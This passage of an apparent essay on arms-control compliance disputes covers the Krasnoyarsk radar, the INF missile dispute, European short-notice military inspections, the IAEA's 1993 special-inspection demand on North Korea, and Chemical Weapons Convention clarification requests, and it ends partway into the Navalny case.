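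The Soviets gave way a year later, in September 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President George H. W. Bush agreeing to dismantle the radar. American officials had reportedly told them that the Senate would be unlikely to approve the next treaty, on long-range missiles and bombers, while the dispute remained open. In October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders, and said it had taken them time to learn the whole truth, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). But Katayev had written his note almost three years earlier, so at least some of the party leadership's own staff knew the truth well before the government admitted it.

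### The missile that Russia said was legal

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. For the treaty's first thirteen years, inspectors could visit missile bases and certain factories, but that right expired in May 2001. After that, each country could monitor the other only with its own satellites and other sensors. The treaty's consultative commission was the Special Verification Commission.

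The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014 of having tested a banned cruise missile. The dispute centered on an exception in the treaty. A country could test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range, but could not then put the same missile on a mobile land launcher. According to the United States, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range of more than 500 kilometers, then fired the same missile a shorter distance from the truck-mounted launcher that its army would use. Each test might have looked legal by itself, but if the missiles were identical, deploying the 9M729 broke the treaty.

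Russia replied that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one. According to Podvig and Woolf, the United States apparently had convincing evidence that the two were the same, but never gave it to Russia or published it. It shared the evidence with some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion. The United States said it had told Russia enough to identify the missile, and Podvig and Woolf think Russia almost certainly had identified it. But the United States did not publicly name the 9M729 until late 2017, or describe the suspicious pattern of tests until November 2018.

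The Special Verification Commission first met on the matter in late 2016, about three years after the first complaint, and met again in December 2017. Before the first meeting, the two governments had argued for years through diplomats and political leaders. The Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation, even as an accident, before discussing how to fix it, so Russia would have had to admit the violation before seeing the US case.

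Russia also had complaints, some of which it had raised as early as 2000. It said that the United States was breaking the treaty by using medium-range missiles as targets in missile defense tests and by flying armed drones. It also objected to land-based American missile defense sites that used the MK-41, a launcher from which US warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States answered that the treaty allowed the target missiles, that a drone able to return and land was an aircraft rather than a missile, and that the land-based launchers lacked the equipment and software to fire Tomahawks. Russia could not verify the claim about the launchers with satellites, just as the United States could not determine the range of the 9M729 from photographs.

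In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the treaty. The next month Russian officers displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign military attachés and journalists near Moscow, and gave its range as 480 kilometers, just under the limit. The United States did not attend and objected that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it on the ground. The display also did not establish whether this was the missile that Russia had fired from the fixed launcher, which was the main point in dispute. On February 2, 2019, the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended on August 2.

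### Politics, stubborn facts and missing inspectors

Podvig and Woolf treat politics as the main explanation. The Krasnoyarsk case supports them, because the radar's location did not change between 1983 and 1989, but Soviet leaders came to want new treaties much more. A 2007 case also supports them. Russia tested an existing single-warhead missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 would normally have forbidden this. The change let Russia deploy hundreds of additional warheads, so it was arguably more important militarily than the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the United States chose not to make an issue of it. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the new missile's container with a red box so that inspectors could tell it from the old missile.

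Bad relations cannot be the whole explanation, because governments that distrusted each other could still agree on a rule that required little of them. In June 1985, in the middle of the radar dispute, the Standing Consultative Commission produced the understanding on air defense equipment at missile test ranges. By September, according to the CIA, American intelligence had seen no further instances of the activity the understanding covered.

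Demolishing the giant radar was expensive, but Washington would accept no cheaper remedy. Later construction had confirmed the Soviet explanation of the 1970s silos, but no explanation could change the fact that Krasnoyarsk was not on the border. The commission could do little in such a case except keep the question open. The facts eventually helped the American side, because Soviet officials found them hard to deny even to each other.

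The missile dispute never reached that point. The two governments disagreed about which missile Russia had tested, and evidence could in principle have settled that. The talks failed partly because the United States withheld its evidence, so the two sides never discussed the same facts.

A right to inspect would have made little difference at Krasnoyarsk. Satellites had already shown what mattered, the congressmen had walked around the site, and Karpov had offered inspections of a modified radar. Access also made little difference at Gomel, where the Americans accused the Soviets of illegally deploying two smaller missile defense radars. US officials visited by invitation in December 1987, but according to the State Department text, nothing they saw changed the American finding.

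Inspectors could have done more about the 9M729. If Russia had let them open the missile and measure its fuel tank and engine, they could have estimated its range, which nobody could do from a closed canister. The United States could also have asked for such an inspection without revealing how it knew about the earlier tests. The result might still have been disputed, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range loosely and Russia could have presented a modified missile. An inspection might not have saved the treaty, since neither government was strongly committed to it by 2018. Even so, without one, the United States had to either expose its intelligence or ask Russia to admit a violation.

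### No commission left

The last US-Russian body of this kind was the Bilateral Consultative Commission, set up under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. It last met in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The commission lost its legal basis when New START expired on February 5, 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months while they talked.

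Those six months ended without a new treaty. Russia had offered to keep to the old limits, but the United States would not hold talks under existing conditions, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November, Russia and its allies were still expressing regret that Russia's proposal had come to nothing, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Either government can still question the other through its embassy, but no nuclear arms treaty between them now provides a commission to discuss the answer.

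## Short-notice military inspections in Europe

The Americans had no right to inspect the Krasnoyarsk radar or the 9M729 missile when they suspected a violation. In Europe, states agreed in 1986 to let one another inspect their armies at short notice, and began doing so the next year. Thousands of inspections followed under two agreements, but few amounted to an accusation.

### The Stockholm Document

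In the 1980s NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each feared that the other might prepare a surprise attack under cover of a training exercise. The *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) was meant to make this harder. The 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, adopted it. Each made a political rather than legal commitment to give 42 days' notice of any large exercise, generally one with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.

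Any state that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection, giving its reasons and the coordinates of the area. The host had to agree within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. A team of up to four could then inspect the area for 48 hours from the ground, the air or both. The inspecting state sent a report to all participating states.

The host had no right to refuse an inspection. It could object to the reasons for one, but this could not "prevent or delay" the inspection. It could keep inspectors out of military installations, vehicles and other sensitive places, provided it did not use these exceptions to hide an exercise. *Europe Security Pact Approved*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that negotiators spent many hours making sure that an inspection team would fly exactly where it wanted to go.

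No state had to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. A country could therefore have used up its quota on inspections by allies and avoided any by its rivals for the rest of the year. An annex committed the participants not to use their alliances in this way, and the Warsaw Pact countries declared that they would not inspect each other. Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia indirectly ended that arrangement in November 1990, according to SIPRI's *CSBMs in the New Europe*, a history of these measures.

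The United States carried out the first inspection, in the Soviet Union, in late August 1987. Britain inspected an exercise in East Germany in September, and the Soviet Union carried out an inspection in Turkey in October. By April 1988 there had been nine inspections, five by the United States and Britain and four by the Soviet Union and East Germany. A British defence minister told Parliament that the inspections had found no evidence of non-compliance (Hansard 1988). The near-even split resembles the balance of complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission, and suggests that governments requested inspections in response to being inspected as well as to pursue doubts.

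Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, later counted 18 inspections. The reports suggested that both sides had wanted to follow the rules in every case, but there were rumors that some inspections had not been conducted in the spirit of the agreement. In December 1990, another British minister said that challenge inspection had become "a routine and regular part" of carrying out the agreement (Hansard, 1990).

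### Quotas in the conventional forces treaty

NATO and the Warsaw Pact had disagreed for years about whether inspections should need a reason. In earlier talks on reducing troops in central Europe, NATO wanted a fixed number of inspections each year, at one point 30 a year for three years. The Warsaw Pact would accept only a handful, and only by challenge (SIPRI, 1988), so every inspection would have implied suspicion.

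The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of both alliances signed in November 1990, combined the two approaches. It limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and each country reported where it kept them. The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published online, set each country's inspection quota as a percentage of the units and storage sites it reported. The quota could include challenge inspections of places the country had not declared.

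| Period | Inspections a state had to accept | Share that could be challenges | For a state with 200 reported units and sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% of its units and sites | Up to 15% | 40, including up to 6 challenges |
| Each of the next three years | 10% | Up to 15% | 20, including up to 3 |
| The following 120 days | 20% | Up to 15% | 40, including up to 6 |
| Each year after that | 15% | Up to 23% | 30, including about 7 |

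The example assumes that no foreign forces are stationed in the country. Even a country with very few units had to accept at least one inspection of each kind a year, though it could refuse the challenge inspection. No state could use more than half of another's yearly quota.

The inspecting state gave at least 36 hours' notice of its team's arrival in the country, but did not have to say where the team would go. The team named its first site between 1 and 16 hours after arriving. If it chose a declared site, the host could not refuse and normally had to get the team there within nine hours. The host therefore had only a few hours to prepare that site.

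For a challenge inspection, the team could name any area of up to 65 square kilometers, with no two points more than 16 kilometers apart. The host had two hours to accept or refuse. Neither side had to give a reason. If the host refused, it had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty. The refused inspection did not count against the quota, so the team could immediately choose another area or a declared site, though the area it had first named remained uninspected. If the host accepted but then delayed access to part of the area for more than four hours, the team could cancel the inspection.

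American teams carried out 44 inspections in the first 120 days, but only one was a challenge inspection, in Belarus, according to FAS's *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations*. Over the next three years they made 45 inspections of declared sites and six challenge inspections, according to *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*, a history of the US inspection agency's work also hosted by FAS. Challenge inspections made up seven of the 95 American inspections. NATO (2006) put the total for all parties at more than 5,000 and later raised it to almost 6,000. These totals probably include visits to watch countries destroy surplus weapons.

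Challenge inspections could cover naval forces, which were exempt from declared-site inspections. In April 1994 an American team used the challenge rules to visit an area at Arkhangelsk, in northern Russia, where coastal defense and naval aviation units were stationed.

Access to declared sites was less certain than the ban on refusals implied. American teams formally recorded seven "ambiguities" in those three years, nearly all about access or site boundaries. At Baranovichi, Belarus, in November 1993, escorts kept inspectors out of areas that the team believed belonged to two missile brigades. Belarus argued that only the host could decide where a declared site ended. The team leader disagreed, recorded the objection and then counted 254 pieces of treaty-limited equipment. Recording the objection let the inspection continue but did not settle the boundary dispute, and Belarusian escorts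 made the same argument at another base less than three months later.

### How inspections became ordinary

The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm Document in 1990 and covered the same states. It kept the limit of three inspections a year and added "evaluation visits" to check the military data that governments now exchanged annually. The 1992 version still said that a state could request an inspection where compliance was "in doubt", but the 1994 version dropped those words. By then, according to SIPRI, inspections had become a routine way to learn about other countries' military activities.

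Inspections were so popular that states used up the quotas in the first months of each year. A country that had received its three inspections by March could refuse another if a crisis began in October. Inspections were also spread unevenly. Between 1992 and early 1997, Britain received seven evaluation visits but only one Vienna Document inspection, in which Russians watched a commando brigade exercise in Scotland (Hansard, 1997).

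Yearly quotas make inspections on request as unremarkable for the host as routine ones. A government with a suspicion can use its next ordinary inspection to visit the site that worries it, without disclosing the suspicion. Defense ministries also have a reason to use their quotas, which expire each year, and regular visits give inspectors and escorts practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no yearly quota of challenge inspections, and no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under it.

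Quotas are probably only part of the reason governments accepted inspectors easily. The first inspections took place as Gorbachev was improving relations with the West, and SIPRI credits those better relations for much of the Stockholm Document's success. Governments may also have had little to hide. The number of exercises large enough to require notice fell from 48 in 1987 to ten in 1990, and only one took place in 2003.

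The large size of tanks also helped. CFE inspectors had no right to enter a building if the escorts objected and its only entrances were doors for people, no more than two meters wide. Escorts could also deny access to any container with a dimension of less than two meters. These rules let the host protect most of its secrets without weakening the inspection much, because a tank could not be hidden in such places. A small weapons laboratory could be, so inspections under the same rules would be of little use against a hidden chemical or biological program.

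The count was incomplete even for tanks. In the statement that reported the 5,000 inspections, NATO also said that some equipment was still unaccounted for and that inspectors could not verify compliance in certain areas.

### Forty-eight hours to explain

Under the Vienna Document's clarification procedure, a state has 48 hours to explain an unusual military activity. If the state that asked is not satisfied with the answer, it can request a meeting, to be held within another 48 hours. Other concerned states may attend. Either side can then ask for a meeting of all the participating states. Since the 1999 version, those states have been able to jointly assess the situation and recommend measures, but they cannot order a state to withdraw troops.

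Governments invoked the procedure three times during the Yugoslav crisis of 1991 and 1992. SIPRI judges that it failed, partly because nobody had defined "unusual" activity, decisions required consensus, and the CSCE had no peacekeepers to send. States could take a friendlier approach when the suspected state wanted to cooperate. When Yugoslavia suspected Bulgaria of massing troops on their border, Bulgaria invited it to fly over and look.

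A reply can also be formally adequate without removing the concern. In 1999 Germany used a separate clarification rule to ask Russia about Zapad-99, an exercise that simulated a NATO attack and allegedly involved up to 50,000 troops. Russia replied that the exercise had not reached the threshold that required notice. Switzerland received a similar answer about another Russian exercise in 2004. A government can keep each part of a large operation below the threshold, or say that it has, and the state asking may be unable to prove otherwise.

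Ukraine used the unusual-activities procedure in April 2021, when Russia was building up forces near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not attend the resulting meeting, and the build-up resumed later that year. In February 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus to explain the large exercise it was holding with Russian troops. According to the online encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, Belarus replied that the exercise was below the reporting threshold. Estonian officials called the answer "insufficient" and thought it showed no interest in transparency.

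On February 11 Ukraine asked Russia for "detailed explanations" of its military activities near the Ukrainian border and in occupied Crimea. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed. On February 13 Ukraine requested a meeting within 48 hours with Russia and the other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), formerly the CSCE. Russia did not attend. Belarus was more forthcoming, and on February 14 the Belarusian and Ukrainian defense ministers agreed to visit exercises in each other's countries. On February 24 Russia invaded Ukraine, sending some of its troops in from Belarus.

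The requests showed which governments were willing to explain themselves. But by then satellite photographs had shown the Russian forces, and what Russia meant to do with them was unclear. Inspectors could have counted the tanks again without learning whether Moscow had decided to attack. Russia had a strong reason to stay silent or lie, because a truthful answer would have revealed the invasion plan. The procedure could help a government that wanted to correct a misunderstanding, as Bulgaria did, but could do little about one preparing for war.

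The CFE inspections had broken down long before. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, after which the NATO members suspended it too. The latest version of the Vienna Document dates from 2011, although 43 states called for an update in December 2020, according to a 2026 copy of the *Vienna Document* article. The document, including its inspection and 48-hour rules, formally remains in effect, but in 2023 Russia stopped sharing the annual military data that evaluation visits are supposed to check.

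## The special inspection demanded of North Korea in 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, has to account for plutonium, which is easier to hide than the tanks inspectors were looking for in Europe. A few kilograms take up no more room than a fist. In February 1993 the agency demanded entry to two sites that North Korea had not declared. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

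### What the safeguards agreement allowed

Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The member declares its nuclear material and facilities, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration. North Korea's agreement, which the IAEA reprinted in its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), followed the standard pattern.

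Article 73 allows the agency to make a special inspection either to check a special report from the state or when the information it has, including the state's own explanations, "is not adequate" for it to do its job. The agency does not have to allege a violation. A special inspection can cover places that routine inspectors cannot visit, including undeclared sites.

But Article 77 requires the agency to consult the state first, and lets it enter additional places only "in agreement with" the state. If they disagree, the dispute can go to the agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states, and then to a three-member arbitral tribunal. Article 18 lets the Board avoid this delay. If the Board decides, after a report from the Director General, who heads the agency, that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to grant it at once, even if arbitration has begun. In practice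 this works much like a vote to approve the inspection. If the state still refuses, the Board can report the matter to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot force entry.

The formal request for a special inspection comes from an international official, whereas in most challenge procedures it comes from a rival government. That should make the request easier to accept.

The agency has rarely used this power. In May 1992 Romania reported that scientists under its previous government had secretly carried out small-scale reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, in December 1985. It asked for a special inspection to confirm this. The new government had little to lose by inviting inspectors, because it could blame the old one. According to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), the Board passed no resolution and had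 the matter reported to the Security Council "for information purposes" only.

### Plutonium that did not match its waste

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On May 4 it submitted its first declaration, which included about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, recounts the official explanation that technicians had separated the plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear center. North Korea said they did this in an unfinished plant at Yongbyon called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It also invited IAEA officials to visit any site in the country, declared or not.

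Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle purified plutonium. The dust in the glove boxes showed when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium that has already formed, and it then builds up again from zero. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three about 16. Dust from a single separation campaign should have given one date, but the analyses pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

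Another test compared the declared plutonium with the declared waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240. Chemical separation does not change that share, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should match, but these did not. Hans Blix, the Director General, told the Security Council that they were like "two gloves which don't match", in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had both plutonium and waste that it had not declared. The measurements also implied that the fuel had been irradiated more heavily than North Korea claimed, and so had contained more plutonium.

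The North Koreans answered that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of the reactor, if true, could explain a few of the discrepancies but not the glove-box measurements.

The chemical analysis also could not show how much plutonium was missing. The amount might be a few tens of grams if the extra material came from a small research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor. Albright, drawing on intelligence as well as the inspections, thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He warned that such estimates could be high because nobody wanted to guess too low.

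### The hidden basement

Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the Security Council that separating one kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. In autumn 1992 the agency began receiving American satellite photographs of two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores.

One site was a building 50 meters long, about 150 meters from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two stories. In later ones, earth had been pushed up around the lower story, turning it into a basement. Trenches between the building and the laboratory suggested that pipes connected them. IAEA officials had visited the building on September 14, before the agency had the pictures. They had seen one story with some military equipment, and had brought nothing that could detect a basement.

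The other was an outdoor site with a pattern of round and square holes in concrete, typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors. The North Koreans had covered it with earth, erased the road and planted trees and shrubs.

Blix first tried to avoid a formal demand. At a meeting in Vienna that began on November 30, he asked the North Korean atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, for a visit under the standing invitation, with permission to take samples. He thought this would be "less dramatic than a special inspection". The North Koreans said that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". Over the following weeks, they said that the places were military sites with no nuclear purpose. They also objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from another country. Blix replied that calling a place military could not exempt it from inspection when there was evidence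 that it was relevant to safeguards.

On February 9, 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites. Choi came to Vienna for two days of talks, which cleared up little. The Board then met in closed session, where the agency's experts explained the chemistry and showed the photographs. On February 25 the Board decided, without a vote, that access was "essential and urgent", and asked Blix to report within a month.

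### From refusal to the Security Council

On March 10 North Korea said it could not consider receiving inspectors because the United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large joint military exercise, and North Korea was in a "state of semi-war". Two days later it gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT. In its statement, it called the American intelligence fabricated and the United States "a belligerent party". It argued that if it opened one military site, the Americans would then demand another.

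Withdrawal takes three months, so the safeguards agreement was still in force. On March 19 Blix offered to discuss arrangements that would protect military secrets, provided inspectors could still do their work and take samples. This was effectively managed access. North Korea replied that it would consult on safeguards in general, but that a special inspection "could not be a matter of discussion". On April 1 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

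On May 11, with China and Pakistan abstaining, the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honor its safeguards agreement but imposed no sanctions. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but still did not let inspectors into the two sites.

### Refusal as evidence

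There is a good case that the demand worked even though North Korea refused access. The agency could not prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium, and a dispute over isotopes could have lasted years. Once the Board had ruled access essential, refusing it was itself a breach, which governments could recognize without understanding the chemistry.

How much a refusal says about the underlying suspicion depends on how likely an innocent state would be to refuse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is hiding something. A violator would refuse inspection 90% of the time, and an innocent state 30% of the time. After a refusal, the suspicion should rise to 75%. If only 10% of innocent states would refuse, it should rise to 90%. If innocent states were as likely to refuse as guilty ones, it should stay at 50%. With *p* as the suspicion beforehand, *v* the chance that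 a violator refuses and *c* the chance that a compliant state does, the suspicion after a refusal is

*pv* / [*pv* + (1 − *p*)*c*].

North Korea had reasons to refuse that were unrelated to plutonium. It was still formally at war with the United States, whose satellites had identified the sites, and a large military exercise was about to begin in South Korea. Any government in that position might hesitate to open a military building to inspectors.

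Even so, the refusal was fairly strong evidence. North Korea had offered to show the agency any site it liked, then withdrew the offer when the agency named these two. Both were inside a nuclear center. The agency wanted to know what was under one floor and to take samples, and it had offered to protect everything else. An innocent government could easily have embarrassed its accusers by opening the basement. But the refusal did not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, which was the most important question for security.

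### What the demand cost

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal 15 days after the Board's decision. Martin (1999) argues that the dispute halted the first American efforts at engagement with North Korea, nearly led to a military confrontation in June 1994, and gave North Korea the leverage to bring the United States to the bargaining table.

The agency then lost its other means of reconstructing the past. In spring 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor. The IAEA wanted to set aside a few hundred fuel rods from known positions, because their irradiation would show whether they had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or had replaced an earlier load. North Korea refused and unloaded the core so fast that by June 2 this was no longer possible. The United States sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them. When the IAEA's Board suspended about $250,000 a year in technical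 aid, North Korea quit the agency. Jimmy Carter, the former American president, flew to Pyongyang and got negotiations restarted.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and related plants in return for a promise of two modern power reactors. It did not have to return to full compliance until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, and the project never got that far. At the end of 2002, North Korea told the inspectors to leave. In its *Report by the Director General* on the break, the IAEA stated that it still could not verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

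The request for a special inspection was not solely to blame for all this. Blix had spent more than two months trying to arrange an ordinary visit, and if he had given up, the agency would have had to accept a declaration it believed was incomplete. The 1994 crisis also had a separate trigger, the unloading of the reactor. But the Board's only plan for a refusal was to refer it to the Security Council, which was not ready to do much. North Korea learned that it could refuse an inspection and then be compensated for freezing its program.

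The North Korean case seems to have made the agency reluctant to demand special inspections. It is not publicly known to have demanded another at an undeclared site, even in Syria, where it suspected that a building Israel bombed in 2007 was a secret reactor. There are other possible explanations, such as the less confrontational tools the agency later acquired. Still, a Director General who expects a refusal has good reason not to ask, because a refusal would force the Board to back down or start a confrontation it might lose. Without a request, however, the agency loses the information that a refusal would provide.

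### Paying to see Kumchang-ri

In the late 1990s the United States gained access to another suspected North Korean site by bargaining. American intelligence had detected a huge underground excavation at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Yongbyon. Niksch (2002), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, cites a classified Defense Intelligence Agency report from late 1997 that concluded the site "possibly could be a nuclear weapons-related facility by 2003". Newspapers reported the suspicion in August 1998, and Congress threatened to stop funding the Agreed Framework.

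North Korea first asked for $300 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. In February 1999 it wanted a million tons of grain, according to Higgins's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. The two governments reached a deal in March. Estimates of its cost differ depending on what is counted as payment. *Foreign Assistance* (2000), by the US General Accounting Office, describes an aid project that followed the deal, with 100,000 tons of food and seed potatoes for North Korean farmers. Niksch puts the price at 500,000 tons or more of new food aid. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* gives 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, the same sum North Korea first requested. American officials insisted that the food was humanitarian, and the United States had given 500,000 tons the year before without any inspection.

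Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999. They measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, crossing them several times by routes they chose. The State Department's report, which Disarmament Diplomacy reprinted as *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), described tunnels of mostly bare rock, with no sign that anybody had installed equipment. According to the summary in FAS's *Kumchangni*, the experts concluded that the site contained no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. As built, it was unsuitable for a reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing. A second team visited in May 2000 and found nothing had changed, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

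The visits settled whether there was a reactor in the tunnels, but not what the tunnels were for. The experts thought the tunnels could still hold a nuclear plant after substantial modifications. Skeptics pointed to satellite pictures of extra vehicles and people at the site before the first visit, and suspected that North Korea had removed equipment. The State Department replied that construction had not reached the stage where any nuclear equipment would be expected. That June, however, its spokesman said the United States still had suspicions about the site's purpose.

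Inspectors who find nothing at one site also learn little about other sites. Niksch mentions reports that American intelligence was watching at least ten other suspicious installations. In *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, Albright and Faragasso (2026) identified a probable test site for nuclear weapon explosives about a kilometer from the tunnels. The site was visible in satellite pictures by 2010. They treat it as separate from the tunnels, which the American teams had found empty.

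North Korea's leaders let Americans film a sensitive underground site at Kumchang-ri in 1999, when the site was empty, which makes their refusal in 1993 look worse. Afterward the state news agency boasted that the visit had put the United States in "an embarrassing position". The comparison is imperfect, because North Korea was paid for access in 1999 and was threatened with the Security Council in 1993. Paying for access also gives a government a reason to dig another empty tunnel so that it can sell access again.

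### A less accusatory way in

The dispute with North Korea, together with the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program after the 1991 Gulf War, persuaded the IAEA's members to strengthen safeguards. The result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must declare much more, including uranium mines and research that uses no nuclear material, and the agency gains a right called complementary access.

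Inspectors can ask to see any building at a declared nuclear site, without any suspicion, to make sure that it contains nothing undeclared. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can take environmental samples. Elsewhere, they can ask for access to resolve an inconsistency, but must normally give the state a chance to explain first. The state can use managed access to protect commercial secrets and sensitive nuclear information. The Board does not have to vote, so a request need not become a public test of the state's honesty. A visit prompted by suspicion can look much like an ordinary one, as it can under the European quotas.

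If North Korea had accepted such a protocol in 1992, the building with the basement might have been easy to inspect. It stood so close to the Radiochemical Laboratory that it could well have counted as part of the same declared site, and inspectors might have asked to see the basement on two hours' notice.

But the protocol is voluntary. According to UNIDIR, the Director General had reported safeguards breaches by eight states to the Board by 2020, and none of those states had an additional protocol in force at the time. A state can also refuse complementary access, as Iran did for several months in 2020. The agency then has to take the matter to the Board, as Blix did in 1993.

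## Requests for clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The head of an international agency demanded access in North Korea, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, that demand has to come from a government. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat in The Hague, inspect declared sites but cannot pursue a suspicion against a state on their own initiative. Article IX sets out how one government can question another. Governments have openly used it to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and Sudan about alleged chlorine attacks, but the answers have not removed the suspicion in either case.

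### From a private letter to a special session

Paragraph 1 of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the parties to consult each other on any matter relating to the convention. Under paragraph 2, one government can put a question directly to another, which has ten days to answer. The two governments can keep the exchange private. Like the charter of the Standing Consultative Commission, the convention lets a government ask about conduct that is merely ambiguous, such as an unusual shipment of chemicals.

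A government that wants stronger backing for its question can go to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 member states. Under paragraph 3, it can ask the Council for help and for any relevant information the Council has. Under paragraph 4, it can ask the Council to obtain an answer from the suspected state. If the doubt persists, it can take several further steps under paragraphs 4 and 7.

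| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Council forwards the request to the suspected state | 24 hours |
| Suspected state answers | 10 days |
| Council passes the answer to the state that asked | 24 hours |
| State that asked requests further clarification | None |
| Council may have the Director-General set up an expert group | None |
| State that asked requests a special session of the Council | None |
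| State that asked requests a special session of the Conference | After 60 days, or sooner if it thinks the matter urgent |

The first round of clarification should take no more than 12 days. After that, the suspected state can be slow to cooperate, because there is no deadline for its second answer or for the experts' report.

The expert group has limited powers. Its members, normally from the Technical Secretariat, "examine all available information and data" and give the Council a factual report, but paragraph 4 gives them no right to enter the suspected state. If that state has supplied nothing, they have to rely on what other governments provide. The Council also has to agree to set up the group, which would presumably take the two-thirds majority normally required for matters of substance, or 28 of its 41 members. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it,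 so on paper it needs less support than an expert group.

States involved in the dispute can attend a special session of the Council even if they are not members. A special session of the Conference, where all 193 parties have a seat, can be held only if at least a third of them, or 65, support it. Either body can recommend measures to resolve the situation.

Under paragraph 5, a suspected state can ask the Council to clarify its own case, so an innocent government doesn't have to wait for its accusers to act. Paragraph 6 requires the Council to tell all the parties about any clarification request, so a government that goes to the Council can't keep its request private, as it could if it asked the other state directly.

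A state can request a challenge inspection without first seeking clarification. Under Article IX, paragraph 2, states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve their doubts by consultation, but "without prejudice" to their right to request an inspection. Unlike the test-ban treaty, Article IX does not require the requesting state to explain why it skipped consultation. A state that receives an evasive answer can request an inspection the same day.

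### Questions and counter-questions over Navalny

Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia in August 2020 and was later taken to Germany for treatment. According to the European Union (2022), laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden, as well as the OPCW, confirmed that the poison was a novichok nerve agent. Russia denied poisoning him. It asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which experts come at a state's invitation, but withdrew the request on December 16, 2020. The European Union (2021) objected that the OPCW had been ready to send its experts.

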